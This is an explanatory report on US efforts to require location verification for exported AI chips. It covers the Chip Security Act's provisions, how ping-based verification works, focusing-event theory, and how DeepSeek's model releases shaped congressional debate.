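# How Events Shift Political Support for AI Chip Governance Requirements

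## What are AI chip governance requirements, and who decides on them?

AI chip governance requirements are legal rules requiring that AI chips, or the companies that sell and run them, support checks on where the chips are or how customers use them. Most of the proposals before the United States Congress concern location. American law forbids companies to ship the most capable chips to China without a licence, but smugglers and resellers have got some there anyway. Since May 2025, lawmakers have therefore been trying to pass a law requiring exporters to be able to show that a chip has not been diverted. Support has shifted with events, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek's model releases, a series of smuggling prosecutions and, in November 2026, an affair involving the chip designer Nvidia and the data-centre company Megaspeed. As of early December 2026, negotiators are deciding whether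 to include chip-security measures in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

### AI chips and the export rules

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Training a large AI model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its output improves. Nearly all the work of training a model, and of running it afterwards, consists of this kind of arithmetic. The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), first developed to draw images in video games. Model developers wire thousands of them together in data centres. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them.

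The American case for keeping the best chips from China is mainly military. Officials argue that hardware which trains a chatbot can also help design and guide weapons and process surveillance data. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made that argument in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), saying that a country exporting such chips needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them. He also spoke of an arms race in AI, a wider argument that would justify keeping chips even from Chinese companies with no military customers.

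The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad restrictions in October 2022. It required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing power and how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. The measure of computing power, now called total processing performance (TPP), is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. Nvidia responded with a version for China that had the same computing power but a slower data link. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-link test, added a test of computing power per unit of chip area, and extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries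 through which chips might reach China.

The US has repeatedly tightened and loosened its policy since then. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences almost worldwide and capped what most countries could buy. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits, and in July it allowed them again. In December 2025 President Trump announced he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

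The newest rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. The rule also addresses remote access, in which a customer in one country uses chips in another over a network. It covers chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold for certain data-centre access is 12 million TPP, roughly what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips supply, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

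Under all of these rules, an exporter names a buyer and a destination, and BIS approves or refuses the export. Once the chip is abroad, BIS depends on company records, tips and occasional visits to detect diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold chip to an unauthorised user or country. Chip governance requirements are meant to give BIS, or the exporter, a more regular way to detect it.

### From paperwork to features in the chip

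The lightest requirements involve only paperwork. A seller keeps a register of serial numbers and destinations, or a data-centre operator certifies every few months that it still holds every chip it bought. Inspections are stricter because someone visits and counts the chips, but their value depends heavily on surprise. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, and that an operator with warning can move incriminating objects before the auditors come. An operator with missing chips would instead borrow or fake some for the day of the inspection.

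Another requirement is location verification by technical means. Location verification covers any method of confirming that a chip is in its authorised place, including inspections and certificates. *Chip Wall*, a law-journal note by Shao (2026), sorts the technical methods into asset-reported, topology-based and delay-based. In an asset-reported method, the device transmits its own position, as a phone does after working it out from satellite signals. A topology-based method infers position from the device's place in the network, for instance from its internet address. A delay-based method times a signal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which opposes the bill, warns that asset-reported and topology-based methods are easy to spoof. That objection is sound as far as it goes, since anyone can route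 traffic through a computer in another country, and it explains why the legislative debate has settled on delay-based methods.

Heavier requirements would monitor or restrict what a chip does. Workload verification would let an outside party confirm what kind of computation a chip has been running. Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area, and a kill switch would let someone disable it remotely. These ideas have been closer to legislation than supporters of the current bill now like to stress. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation, contains the bill as Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025. That version would have ordered the Secretary of Commerce to study workload verification and ways to change how a chip functions after someone has acquired it illicitly. Huizenga's June 2026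 redraft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), omitted both subjects.

### How ping-based location verification works

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes location verification as a key proposal for stronger enforcement of the export controls. The most discussed version is ping-based. It times a signed message's round trip between a chip and a trusted server to calculate the maximum distance between them.

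1. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, a fresh random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key. In the design in ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, co-written by a company that sells location-checking software, the key is unique to the chip and sits in an isolated part of the hardware from which nobody can extract it.
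3. The server receives the signed reply, stops the clock and checks the signature against its record for that chip. A valid signature shows that this particular chip answered, and not a program imitating it.
4. The server turns the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Without the fresh random number, someone could record a signed reply and replay it from a computer near the server.

The conversion in the last step rests on a physical limit. Call the distance *d*, the round-trip time *t* and the speed of the signal *v*. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so the trip takes at least 2*d*/*v*. Cables bend, routers hold messages in queues and the chip needs a moment to compute its signature, but all of these only make *t* longer. Therefore:

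*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, so the signal can have covered at most 2,000 km there and back, and the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A cautious regulator might instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, in case the signal travelled over a radio link faster than fibre. That would raise the maximum distance to 1,500 km.

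The usefulness of such a result depends on where the server is. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be on Hainan island or the Chinese mainland, even on the cautious figure, because Hainan, the nearest substantial part of China, is more than 1,900 km away. The chip could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or Jakarta. The same response time to a server in Taipei would be much less informative, because the coast of Fujian is less than 200 km away and the circle includes Shanghai and Hong Kong. A server in Taipei could rule out China only if the chip responded in under two milliseconds. Several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be inside all of their circles.

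Greater precision therefore requires more infrastructure. *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km) and says a software update is enough to install it. If 80 km is treated as a strict bound, the round trip can take only 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip needs to produce its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the bound. Reaching the advertised accuracy would require either a trusted server close to each data centre or a careful correction for ordinary delays, and a corrected figure is an estimate that an adversary can try to skew. A looser bound is often enough for the export rules, because the question is usually whether a chip is in China rather than exactly where it is.

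A fast reply to the location test can show that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one doesn't show that it has moved, because network congestion, an indirect cable route or a busy processor could cause the same delay as a move to Shenzhen. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, unplugged, in a data centre with no outside connection, or gone. The test also doesn't detect remote use, so a chip that passes every time in Malaysia may be working all day for a customer in Beijing.

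### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447, with a Senate companion, S. 1705) on 26 March 2026. Its central provision, which Rehman quotes, gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the techniques must be feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment. Read literally, this would exclude a method that matures six months later from the first round of requirements.

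The drafts from before and after the committee's vote largely agree on which chips to cover. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) and Huizenga's June 2026 redraft both start from BIS's categories for advanced AI chips (3A090) and the computers that contain them (4A090). Within those categories, both apply the duty to products for data centres. The 2026 text explicitly excludes ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic, and it does not cover chips inside the United States.

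The term "chip security mechanism" is broader than it sounds. The same two drafts give four ways to satisfy it:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements by a company with US headquarters, or its subsidiary, that it can account for every chip and keeps them under continuous, secure control (the June text also admits other entities that the Secretary judges reliable);
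- ping-based location verification through a trusted server;
- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds able to show, with significant confidence, where the chip is or that nobody has diverted it.

The Secretary of Commerce chooses among these methods. Under the June text, the choice may differ by region and by company, so an American cloud provider in Norway could file attestations while a reseller in Southeast Asia responds to pings. Newspapers that refer to "chip tracking" therefore overstate what the bill requires. Depending on how much the Secretary favours tracking, they could carry out the Act with audits and certificates alone or use it to build a network of ping servers.

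The committee's deadlines are later than those in the original bill, and one duty became a power.

| Provision | As introduced, May 2025 | As the committee passed it, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Reporting of diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
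| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Secretary must, within two years of the assessment, if appropriate | Secretary may, within two years of the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026 on the committee's terms, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027. Stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030, if at all. Rehman notes that these dates are outer limits, so Commerce could move sooner.

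The committee changed what triggers a report to BIS, as well as the timing. In the AGORA copy of the original bill, a licence holder had to alert BIS on obtaining "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or the wrong hands, or had been tampered with. Under the committee's version, Commerce must write a rule requiring that BIS be told whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A report would therefore no longer require evidence of diversion. This suits a ping test, because a missing chip gives no response, which doesn't prove diversion, but it could also send BIS many reports about broken equipment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund still describes the older arrangement, saying that companies would notify the authorities only on credible evidence. Huizenga's June redraft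 makes the reporting requirement optional.

Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, but it would not be required to. Rehman considers this a flaw, partly because such records could later help verify an AI treaty.

Supporters emphasize a clause on kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the wording in the July 2025 and June 2026 drafts is narrower. Under the clause, nothing in the measure may be construed to direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing. This stops anyone from reading the Act as an order to install a kill switch. It does not prohibit a chipmaker from building one, and the June text expressly preserves the government's other enforcement powers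 under export law. Lawyers could differ on whether the clause would restrain a Secretary who tried to require a kill switch under the open-ended fourth option. The two drafts give similar protection against any reading that would mandate location hardware, which is one reason the discussion has centred on software.

### Who decides, and who presses them

Congress can write the requirements into law, and in mid-November 2026 it was considering three chip-security bills for the Senate's version of the NDAA, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). BIS would write and enforce the detailed rules. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees and $12 million through 2031 for this work. The White House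 can sign or veto the bill, and it can also direct BIS without one. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule on remote access, it stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

Chipmakers mostly oppose a mandate. Their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. However, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet them. Advocacy groups mostly push for a mandate. The day before the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill, FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged the committee's members to support it. Allied and partner governments have no vote, but they host many of the data centres that auditors would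 need to enter. The June redraft would require Commerce to explain how its rules apply in countries whose laws restrict the movement of data.

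## What is a focusing event, and how can its effect be measured?

A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon event that draws attention to a problem because the public and policymakers learn of a harm or risk at about the same time. Oil spills, earthquakes and plane crashes are the standard examples. Political scientists use the idea to explain why governments can leave a problem alone for years and then legislate within months. The idea is easy to misuse, because a law can follow an event without being influenced by it. The Chip Security Act, for example, has been before Congress for nineteen months, long enough for almost any vote on it to come soon after a smuggling story.

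### Birkland's definition

The American political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He used it loosely, for a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), narrowed it so that researchers could count events and compare them. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper Birkland co-wrote, quote the definition in full. Its conditions are these:

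- The event is sudden, so officials have had little time to prepare a response and can plausibly say that nobody foresaw it.
- It is relatively rare. People get used to harms that recur every week.
- It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, which means that a near miss can qualify.
- The actual or possible harm falls on a definable area or "community of interest", a group with a shared stake, such as fishermen or airline passengers.
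- Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously", so officials and established lobbies cannot agree on a description of it before everyone else has heard.

Birkland used the term *potential* focusing event because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract. The word "potential" also keeps the theory from being circular. If researchers applied the term "focusing event" only to events that changed policy, focusing events would change policy by definition.

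### Streams, windows and long periods of stability

Kingdon's wider theory explains why an event is rarely enough by itself. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, meaning that people can think about the same problem in more than one way. It divides the policy process into three streams. The problem stream contains the problems competing for officials' attention and the statistics, programme reviews and events that draw attention to them. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream covers party control, the preferences of interest groups and what elected officials take to be the national mood.

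A policy window is a short period in which attention, an available proposal and political will coincide, so a measure can pass. Kingdon expected somebody to bring them together, usually an advocate who had been waiting with a proposal. In the chip debate, a smuggling case belongs to the problem stream and the text of the Chip Security Act to the policy stream. An event can help open the window, but passing a measure still requires a written bill and a majority.

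Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones sought to explain why American policy mostly changes little from year to year but occasionally changes a great deal at once. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones 2000) gives the example of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, which Congress created in a single step in 1965. Baumgartner and Jones trace the pattern to limited attention. Congress cannot consider everything, so it leaves most subjects to a few committees, agencies and affected industries, which tend to absorb complaints and carry on as before. When a subject attracts wide attention, new participants arrive with new descriptions of the problem, and each move encourages others.

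True, Jones and Baumgartner, in *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, describe institutional friction, meaning the resistance within institutions to turning public priorities into government decisions. They compared several kinds of government activity and found that friction accounted for most of the pattern of stability and sudden change. A speech meets little friction, a BIS rule somewhat more, and an Act of Congress a great deal. An event should therefore affect hearings and speeches first, agency rules next and statutes last. If no law has passed six months after an event, that is only weak evidence that the event had no effect.

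### What Birkland found

*After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and activity in Congress to gauge how each kind of event affected the agenda. The effect depended heavily on which groups were already organised. Seismologists and engineers formed a professional community that could use a large earthquake to argue for research and better building standards. Hurricanes had no comparable community, and Congress talked mostly about relief. Oil spills set environmental groups against the oil and shipping industries, while the nuclear debate was so polarised that each side could interpret an accident to fit its existing beliefs. Birkland's 1998 article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* took up the same theme, and Mowl describes it in a course memo as a study of how events shift the balance of power among groups.

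In the 2021 paper, DeLeo and colleagues measured attention by counting mentions of emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record*, the official transcript of floor proceedings, and in *New York Times* headlines and opening paragraphs. They did this for each of the 103 quarters from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They then used a regression model designed for counts to estimate how far each count rose with the number of human cases. To compare outbreaks of very different sizes, they measured each in standard deviations, a unit of how much its case numbers usually varied.

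| Outbreak | One standard deviation, in cases | Reported rise in *Congressional Record* entries |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | about 1,729,000 | about 70% |
| Avian influenza | about 8 | 32% |
| SARS | about 685 | 16% |

For the *New York Times*, the paper reported a rise of more than 300% with COVID-19. Its percentages are rough because it takes them directly from the model's coefficients, a shortcut that works only for small values. In a standard model of this type, the COVID-19 coefficient for Congress, 0.706, would mean that entries roughly doubled. The estimates are also based on only nine months of the pandemic.

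Even so, eight extra cases of avian influenza in a quarter were associated with about a third more discussion in Congress, while swine influenza, which made hundreds of thousands of people ill, had no statistically reliable effect there. Members were apparently responding to what avian influenza might become. This is relevant to AI chips because the case for controlling them also concerns harm that mostly hasn't happened yet.

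COVID-19 met few of Birkland's conditions. It spread over weeks, affected the whole world, and was known to health officials before most of the public. Congress still enacted eleven COVID-19 laws between March and the third quarter of 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. So an event can fit the definition badly and still have enormous effects. But nearly all of that legislation paid for relief, testing or treatment, and it did little to prevent another pandemic.

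### Why the law so often stays the same

Attention is much easier to produce than legislation, which requires, among other things, an organised group with a proposal ready. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, looks at past crises for lessons about AI. One example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a family of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft existed years before governments were willing to agree to it, so they could move quickly once they were. Institutions also matter. The paper found that after the 2008 financial crisis, governments mainly gave more power to existing central banks and finance ministries.

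Rival explanations of an event's cause are a further obstacle. School shootings regularly dominate the news and Congress's agenda but produce little legislation. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this partly to groups on each side flooding the debate with their own account of the cause, which leaves less room for other accounts. Birkland (2019) argued in a conference draft that an event's fixed time and place does not settle such disputes. People can agree that a tanker hit a reef on a certain night and still disagree about whether the captain, the company or the ship's design was to blame. DeepSeek's releases drew the same kind of dispute. Some commentators took them as proof that export controls were futile, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion.

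Attention then fades, a pattern the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972. Alarm rises quickly, but people lose interest as they begin to see what a solution would cost. Opponents of a measure can therefore benefit just by delaying it.

Some laws change little. Birkland (2009) noted that disasters create domestic pressure to "do something", which a legislature can satisfy by giving more money to an existing programme. DeLeo and colleagues warn against treating a new law as proof that anyone learned from the event. A chip-security law would raise this doubt if Commerce carried it out entirely through annual certificates.

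### Sudden events and slow revelations

Researchers distinguish focusing events from indicators, the statistics and reports that make a problem visible over time. Court filings and leaked documents fall between the two. The public may learn of a smuggling ring suddenly, but months after prosecutors did and long after the chips left. As such cases accumulate, each new one is less surprising, and together they amount to a statistic.

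Such cases can still move policy. DeLeo and colleagues place events and indicators on a continuum because evidence that accumulates quickly can have much the same effect as a shock. They also cite research on floods by the policy scholar Kristin O'Donovan, who found that policy windows tend to open after accumulated experience rather than one-off events. On that view, Congress's change of mind should not be attributed to any single smuggling case.

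The chip episodes meet Birkland's conditions unevenly.

| Episode | Sudden? | Rare? | Known to officials and public together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's release of its R1 model, January 2025 | Yes, for most people | Yes | Nearly |
| Smuggling prosecutions | Only on the day of the announcement | Less so with each case | No, investigators knew first |
| Diversion through Singapore and Malaysia | No, reports built up | No | No |
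| Chinese training in offshore data centres | No | No, a continuing practice | No |
| Nvidia–Megaspeed affair, November 2026 | Partly; the press had reported a US inquiry in 2025 | Fairly | No |

DeepSeek comes closest. All five events arguably reveal a possible harm, although people dispute its size. They meet the concentration criterion least well, because the feared damage to American security from a diverted chip is spread over the whole country, not concentrated in a particular town or trade. An oil spill, by contrast, ruins the catches of particular fishermen, who then have a reason to lobby Washington. In the chip debate, that pressure has to come from advocacy groups and members of Congress who already have an interest in China, so an event's effect depends more on them.

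### What researchers have found about AI

Events played little part in early AI policy. In *Looking through a policy window*, Schiff analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US government had gathered between 2016 and 2020 and found minimal attention to focusing events. Most newer research is about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A product launch is an unusual focusing event because it need not harm anyone. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public reactions to ChatGPT, proposes widening the concept to include launches and public prototypes. Under Birkland's definition, a launch would count only if it revealed a danger, and many in Washington described DeepSeek's launch as doing so.

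*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament and the legislatures of Singapore and Switzerland. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all of them after ChatGPT's release, but its focus reflected each country's existing concerns. American speakers emphasised defence, for instance, while Singapore's linked AI to innovation and jobs. By mid-2025 the race with China had become the dominant AI concern in Congress, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). Legislators who already saw AI as a defence matter were ready to see a Chinese model or a smuggled chip as a threat.

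Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the European Parliament's narratives about AI barely changed between 2020 and 2024, even after ChatGPT's release, according to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two studies are compatible despite appearing to conflict, because politicians can talk far more about a subject without changing their narratives about it. Laws can also change while narratives stay the same. In June 2023, for example, the Parliament added duties for the makers of large general models to its version of the AI Act.

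*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that the British government changed its approach to AI governance in response to a perceived crisis, after people framed the new models as a threat to humanity. Events can also strengthen the companies that a government might want to regulate. *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) treats ChatGPT as a focusing event that helped large technology firms concentrate power and become key actors in policymaking. Nvidia is in a comparable position in the chip debate because it designs the chips, so legislators who want to know whether location verification works have to ask Nvidia, among others.

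### Four tests for attributing a change to an event

Most of this research measures talk, and there are too few chip episodes for a regression like the one on diseases. Deciding whether an event changed a particular measure requires a closer look at that measure's history. Four questions help:

1. Had lawmakers or officials scheduled the measure before the event? If a committee had already set the date of a vote, the event cannot explain why the vote took place, though it may explain the margin.
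2. Do decision-makers cite the event? Silence counts against an effect. Citation alone proves little, because politicians attach whatever is in the news to things they already wanted.
3. Did votes or positions change? One opponent who switches sides is better evidence than ten supporters who give another speech.
4. Did the text change? A new clause that deals with something the event revealed is hard to explain in any other way.

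The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is one of Birkland's cases of a focusing event. The tanker ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with breaking a long deadlock and leading to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

The proposal predated the spill. On 16 March, eight days before the accident, Representative Walter Jones of North Carolina introduced the bill that became the Act. Congress had failed to agree on similar bills since the 1970s, and nothing suggests that this one was about to pass. Citation of the spill is easy to establish because the Act devotes a whole title to Prince William Sound.

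The House passed its version by 375 to 5 that November, and in August 1990 neither chamber recorded a vote against the final text. These near-unanimous votes don't show who had changed position. The outcome of the old dispute is more informative. Earlier bills had stalled largely over whether federal law should override stricter state liability rules, and the Act let states keep those rules, so the side that wanted a federal override had given way.

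The clearest evidence of the *Exxon Valdez* spill's effect is in the text of the Act, which required double hulls on new tankers and barred from Prince William Sound any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons after 22 March 1989. The Prince William Sound clause must have been added after Jones introduced the bill, because the spill had not happened yet. The *Exxon Valdez* may still get too much of the credit for the Act, since three more spills occurred within two days in June 1989, in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and Texas, while Congress was working on the legislation.

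## What did DeepSeek's model releases change in Washington?

DeepSeek's releases persuaded many people in Washington that China was closer behind the United States than they had thought. Members of Congress responded by asking for tighter controls of almost every kind, and chip tracking was at first a small part of these requests. Most of the chips DeepSeek reportedly owned in early 2025 were types Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China, so location checks on those chips would not have revealed a violation. The link between DeepSeek and chip tracking became stronger a year later, when a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a new model on chips that nobody could lawfully ship to China.

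### The releases and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the fund, started DeepSeek in 2023. The company released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, it released R1, which added a stage of reinforcement learning to V3. That stage rewards the model for solving problems with checkable answers, and the model learns to work through a problem before answering.

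By 27 January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion, about 17% of its market value, in one day. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes both events. Investors apparently reasoned that if strong models needed so few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. Its shares had mostly recovered by March. Meanwhile, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had announced plans to spend nearly 50% more on AI chips and data centres in 2025 than in 2024.

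Washington became alarmed a month after the most important technical news. In his late January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting as engineering. DeepSeek had said in December which chips it used and for how long, but few politicians noticed until the app and the share price made the news.

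### What the $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with a slower data link that Nvidia made for China after the October 2022 rules. The report measures the work in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) and assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
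|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, including reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Running continuously, 2,048 chips would need about 54 days for the pre-training, which is consistent with the engineers' report that it took less than two months.

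DeepSeek's total of roughly $6 million excludes earlier research and trial runs, as its engineers stated. It also leaves out salaries, the extra training that produced R1 and the computing needed to serve users. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times that total. Many people nevertheless compared the cost of this one successful training run with the billions that American AI companies were spending in total. Amodei made a closer comparison with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

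### Had the export controls failed?

One response was that the controls had failed, or had even helped China. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after Nvidia's shares fell, argued that the rules might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. This argument has some merit, since DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to overlap computation with the movement of data between chips, which is especially useful when the links are slow. The analyst Ben Thompson took these design choices as strong evidence that DeepSeek really had used H800s.

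But a shortage can shape a company's engineering without making the company better off. CSIS pointed out that every leading AI company was trying to become more efficient, and that High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficiency before the controls existed. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with more chips. CSIS added that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so any extra chips for China would have meant fewer for other customers, most of them American.

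Amodei argued that V3's cost was roughly what one should expect. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given standard fell about fourfold each year. He also judged that V3 trailed the leading American models by about as much as if they had been trained on half the budget. Together, these estimates imply that a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits his description of Claude's cost. Amodei had an interest in the answer, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he had called for stronger controls a few weeks before. But CSIS also concluded that DeepSeek's gains continued an existing trend, and that the surprise was that a Chinese company had made them.

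The strongest evidence against the claim that the controls had failed is that DeepSeek trained V3 on chips sold before the rules were tightened. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) noted that the Commerce Department recognised the gap in its rules a month after issuing them in October 2022, but didn't close it until October 2023. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months of that year, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. V3 therefore showed what a talented team could do with chips that the United States had let it buy. The first version of the controls had failed to keep powerful chips from China, but V3 could not show whether the later version would work.

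DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave some reason to think that chip restrictions might hold the company back. In July 2024 he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. He also estimated that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results. DeepSeek still went on to release V3 despite the restrictions.

### Tighter limits or better tracking?

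The opposite response was to tighten the controls because DeepSeek had relied on American chips. RAND argued that DeepSeek would have struggled more if Commerce had acted sooner. Amodei wanted to ban the H20, which he considered less efficient for training models but more efficient for running them.

This response fits the purchase dates better, although it mostly supports stricter limits on what companies may sell. CSIS reported SemiAnalysis's rough breakdown of the chips that High-Flyer and DeepSeek held, which can be compared with the rules in force at the time.

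| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could lawfully sell it to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until the October 2022 rules |
| H800 | 10,000 | From its launch until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | From its launch until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

Only the H100s, 10,000 of the 60,000 chips, would clearly have been contraband. High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls. If the company bought its H800s and H20s while they were on sale, location verification would have found the other 50,000 chips in China, where Nvidia's customers were allowed to have them. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's advances complied fully with the export controls. Amodei replied that any H100s must have been smuggled, though he didn't know whether DeepSeek had any.

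DeepSeek's efficiency also affects how reliable chip tracking would need to be. If about 2,000 chips are enough for a strong model, a few missed shipments could supply enough to train one. Amodei was concerned with AI smarter than nearly all humans, which he expected to require millions of chips. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. A tracking system that misses some chips could therefore still be adequate for his purpose, but it would be much less useful for preventing another model like V3.

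### The Select Committee's letter and report

The House Select Committee on China, which investigates and makes recommendations but cannot advance bills, took up DeepSeek first. On 30 January 2025 its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the national security adviser, Mike Waltz. In the letter, which appears in the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025), they rejected the argument that export controls had failed. They asked the administration to consider restricting the H20 and to keep Chinese AI models out of federal agencies and critical infrastructure. They also wanted strict licensing for countries such as Singapore unless those countries stopped chips from passing through to China. They did not ask for any tracking feature in the chips.

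The letter was part of a review of export controls that Trump had ordered on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek can't explain the review, but it gave the two lawmakers an example to present to the reviewers. They carelessly wrote that DeepSeek's latest model had made extensive use of H20s, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* names only H800s.

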